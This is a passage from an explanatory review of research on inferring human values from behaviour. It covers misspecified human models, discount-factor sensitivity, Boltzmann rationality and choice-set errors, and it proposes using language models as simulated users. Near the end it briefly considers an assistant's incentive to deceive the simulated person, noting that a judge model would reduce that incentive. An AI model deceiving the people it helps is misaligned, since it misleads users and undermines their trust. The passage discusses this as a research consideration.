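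No model of human behavior will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, as in steering. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the human model assumes, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the model's behaviour at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. They argue that real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

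The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The human model's error is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to actions and the true probabilities, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour reveals more about values. If this holds, improving the human model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred values can be.

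The result depends on a condition that Hong and colleagues explain with ice cream: if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that simple cases break this condition. Temptation may be one, because the more delicious a pastry is, the further someone who expects to be tempted may walk to avoid it.

They also recorded ten people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. A learner had to infer the pad's position from the behaviour of a network that imitated them. The learner's estimates steadily improved as the researchers made its human model less like a near-perfect pilot and more like the imitated players. This supports the prediction that learned human models help most where people err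 systematically.

Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They proved that if the observer is wrong by any amount about the agent's discount factor, which sets how much the agent discounts the future at each step, the inferred values can be almost unrelated to the true ones. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

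For example, suppose an agent gains 99 points for entering a room and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. To an agent that values points one step away at 99% of their present worth, a visit is worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 points. To an agent that values them at 98%, it is worth 1 point. If all the points are multiplied by a million, a visit is worth a million points to the second agent and still nothing to the first. An observer that confuses the two agents can therefore miss a very strong motive or infer one that doesn't exist.

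Skalse and Abate object to two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. The first is that only one set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. The second is that a small numerical difference between two sets of values is harmless. For example, if one person values A at 0.01 more than B and another values B at 0.01 more than A, their values are numerically close, but a helper should choose A for the first person and B for the second.

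The two papers disagree partly because they assume different amounts of prior knowledge about what someone might want. Hong and colleagues' learners had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate considered every possible reward function, including strange ones with huge rewards that cancel out. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst errors, as long as the true one is not ruled out. So knowledge of what people are likely to want, P(goal) in Bayes' rule, may protect a value learner from the effects of small mistakes about how people plan.

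Skalse and Abate note that an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β, the parameter for how reliably people choose, and still rank all courses of action correctly if the rest of its human model is right. Overestimating how reliably people choose is therefore less dangerous than misjudging how they weigh the future. Language models overestimate how rational people are, and the consequences depend on whether they only underestimate people's random errors or also miss their systematic ones.

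In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming an agent was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the agent's systematic errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. A learner that knew which bias an agent had could sometimes learn more from it than from a rational agent.

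An observer can also be wrong about what someone was able to do. If roadworks had closed Clara's shorter route, her detour would reveal nothing about how she feels about pastries. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, this kind of mistake leads a robot to infer the opposite of what the person values. It also found that some of these mistakes do much less damage than others, so designers could deliberately err in the safer direction.

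### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A hand-written planner covers only the goals its programmers thought of, but any real detour has many possible explanations. Clara might want a pastry, be avoiding a former colleague, or have read about the roadworks. Gelpí and colleagues use a language model to generate the explanations, so nobody has to decide beforehand which facts about the world might matter. They see this as an important advantage of their method.

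Other recent work combines explicit reasoning about minds with learned models. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent through planning, so that a machine can imitate them after only a few examples. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) represents other minds as computer programs. When AutoToM helped people in a simulated home, it only had to work out what they were trying to do, which is easier than finding out whether they would be better off doing something else.

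A language model could supply what the behaviour predictor lacks in Clara's case. People have written a lot about temptation and regret, so the model is likely to suggest that someone who buys a pastry every morning might wish they didn't. It could also ask her. Neither the suggestion nor her answer would settle the matter, because the model would estimate how likely each explanation is from other people's writing, and Clara might not answer frankly.

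Laidlaw and colleagues propose using a language model as the human model. It would play a person with a task to complete, and an assistant would practise helping it over a whole conversation. A second language model, which knew the task, would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it would not know the task at first. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated person, since doing so would not fool the judge. But it would learn to help the kind of person the language model portrays. If that person were more rational than real users, the assistant might expect too much of the people it works with, as the agents trained by self-play did. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training the simulated person further on real conversations, which could correct some of this.
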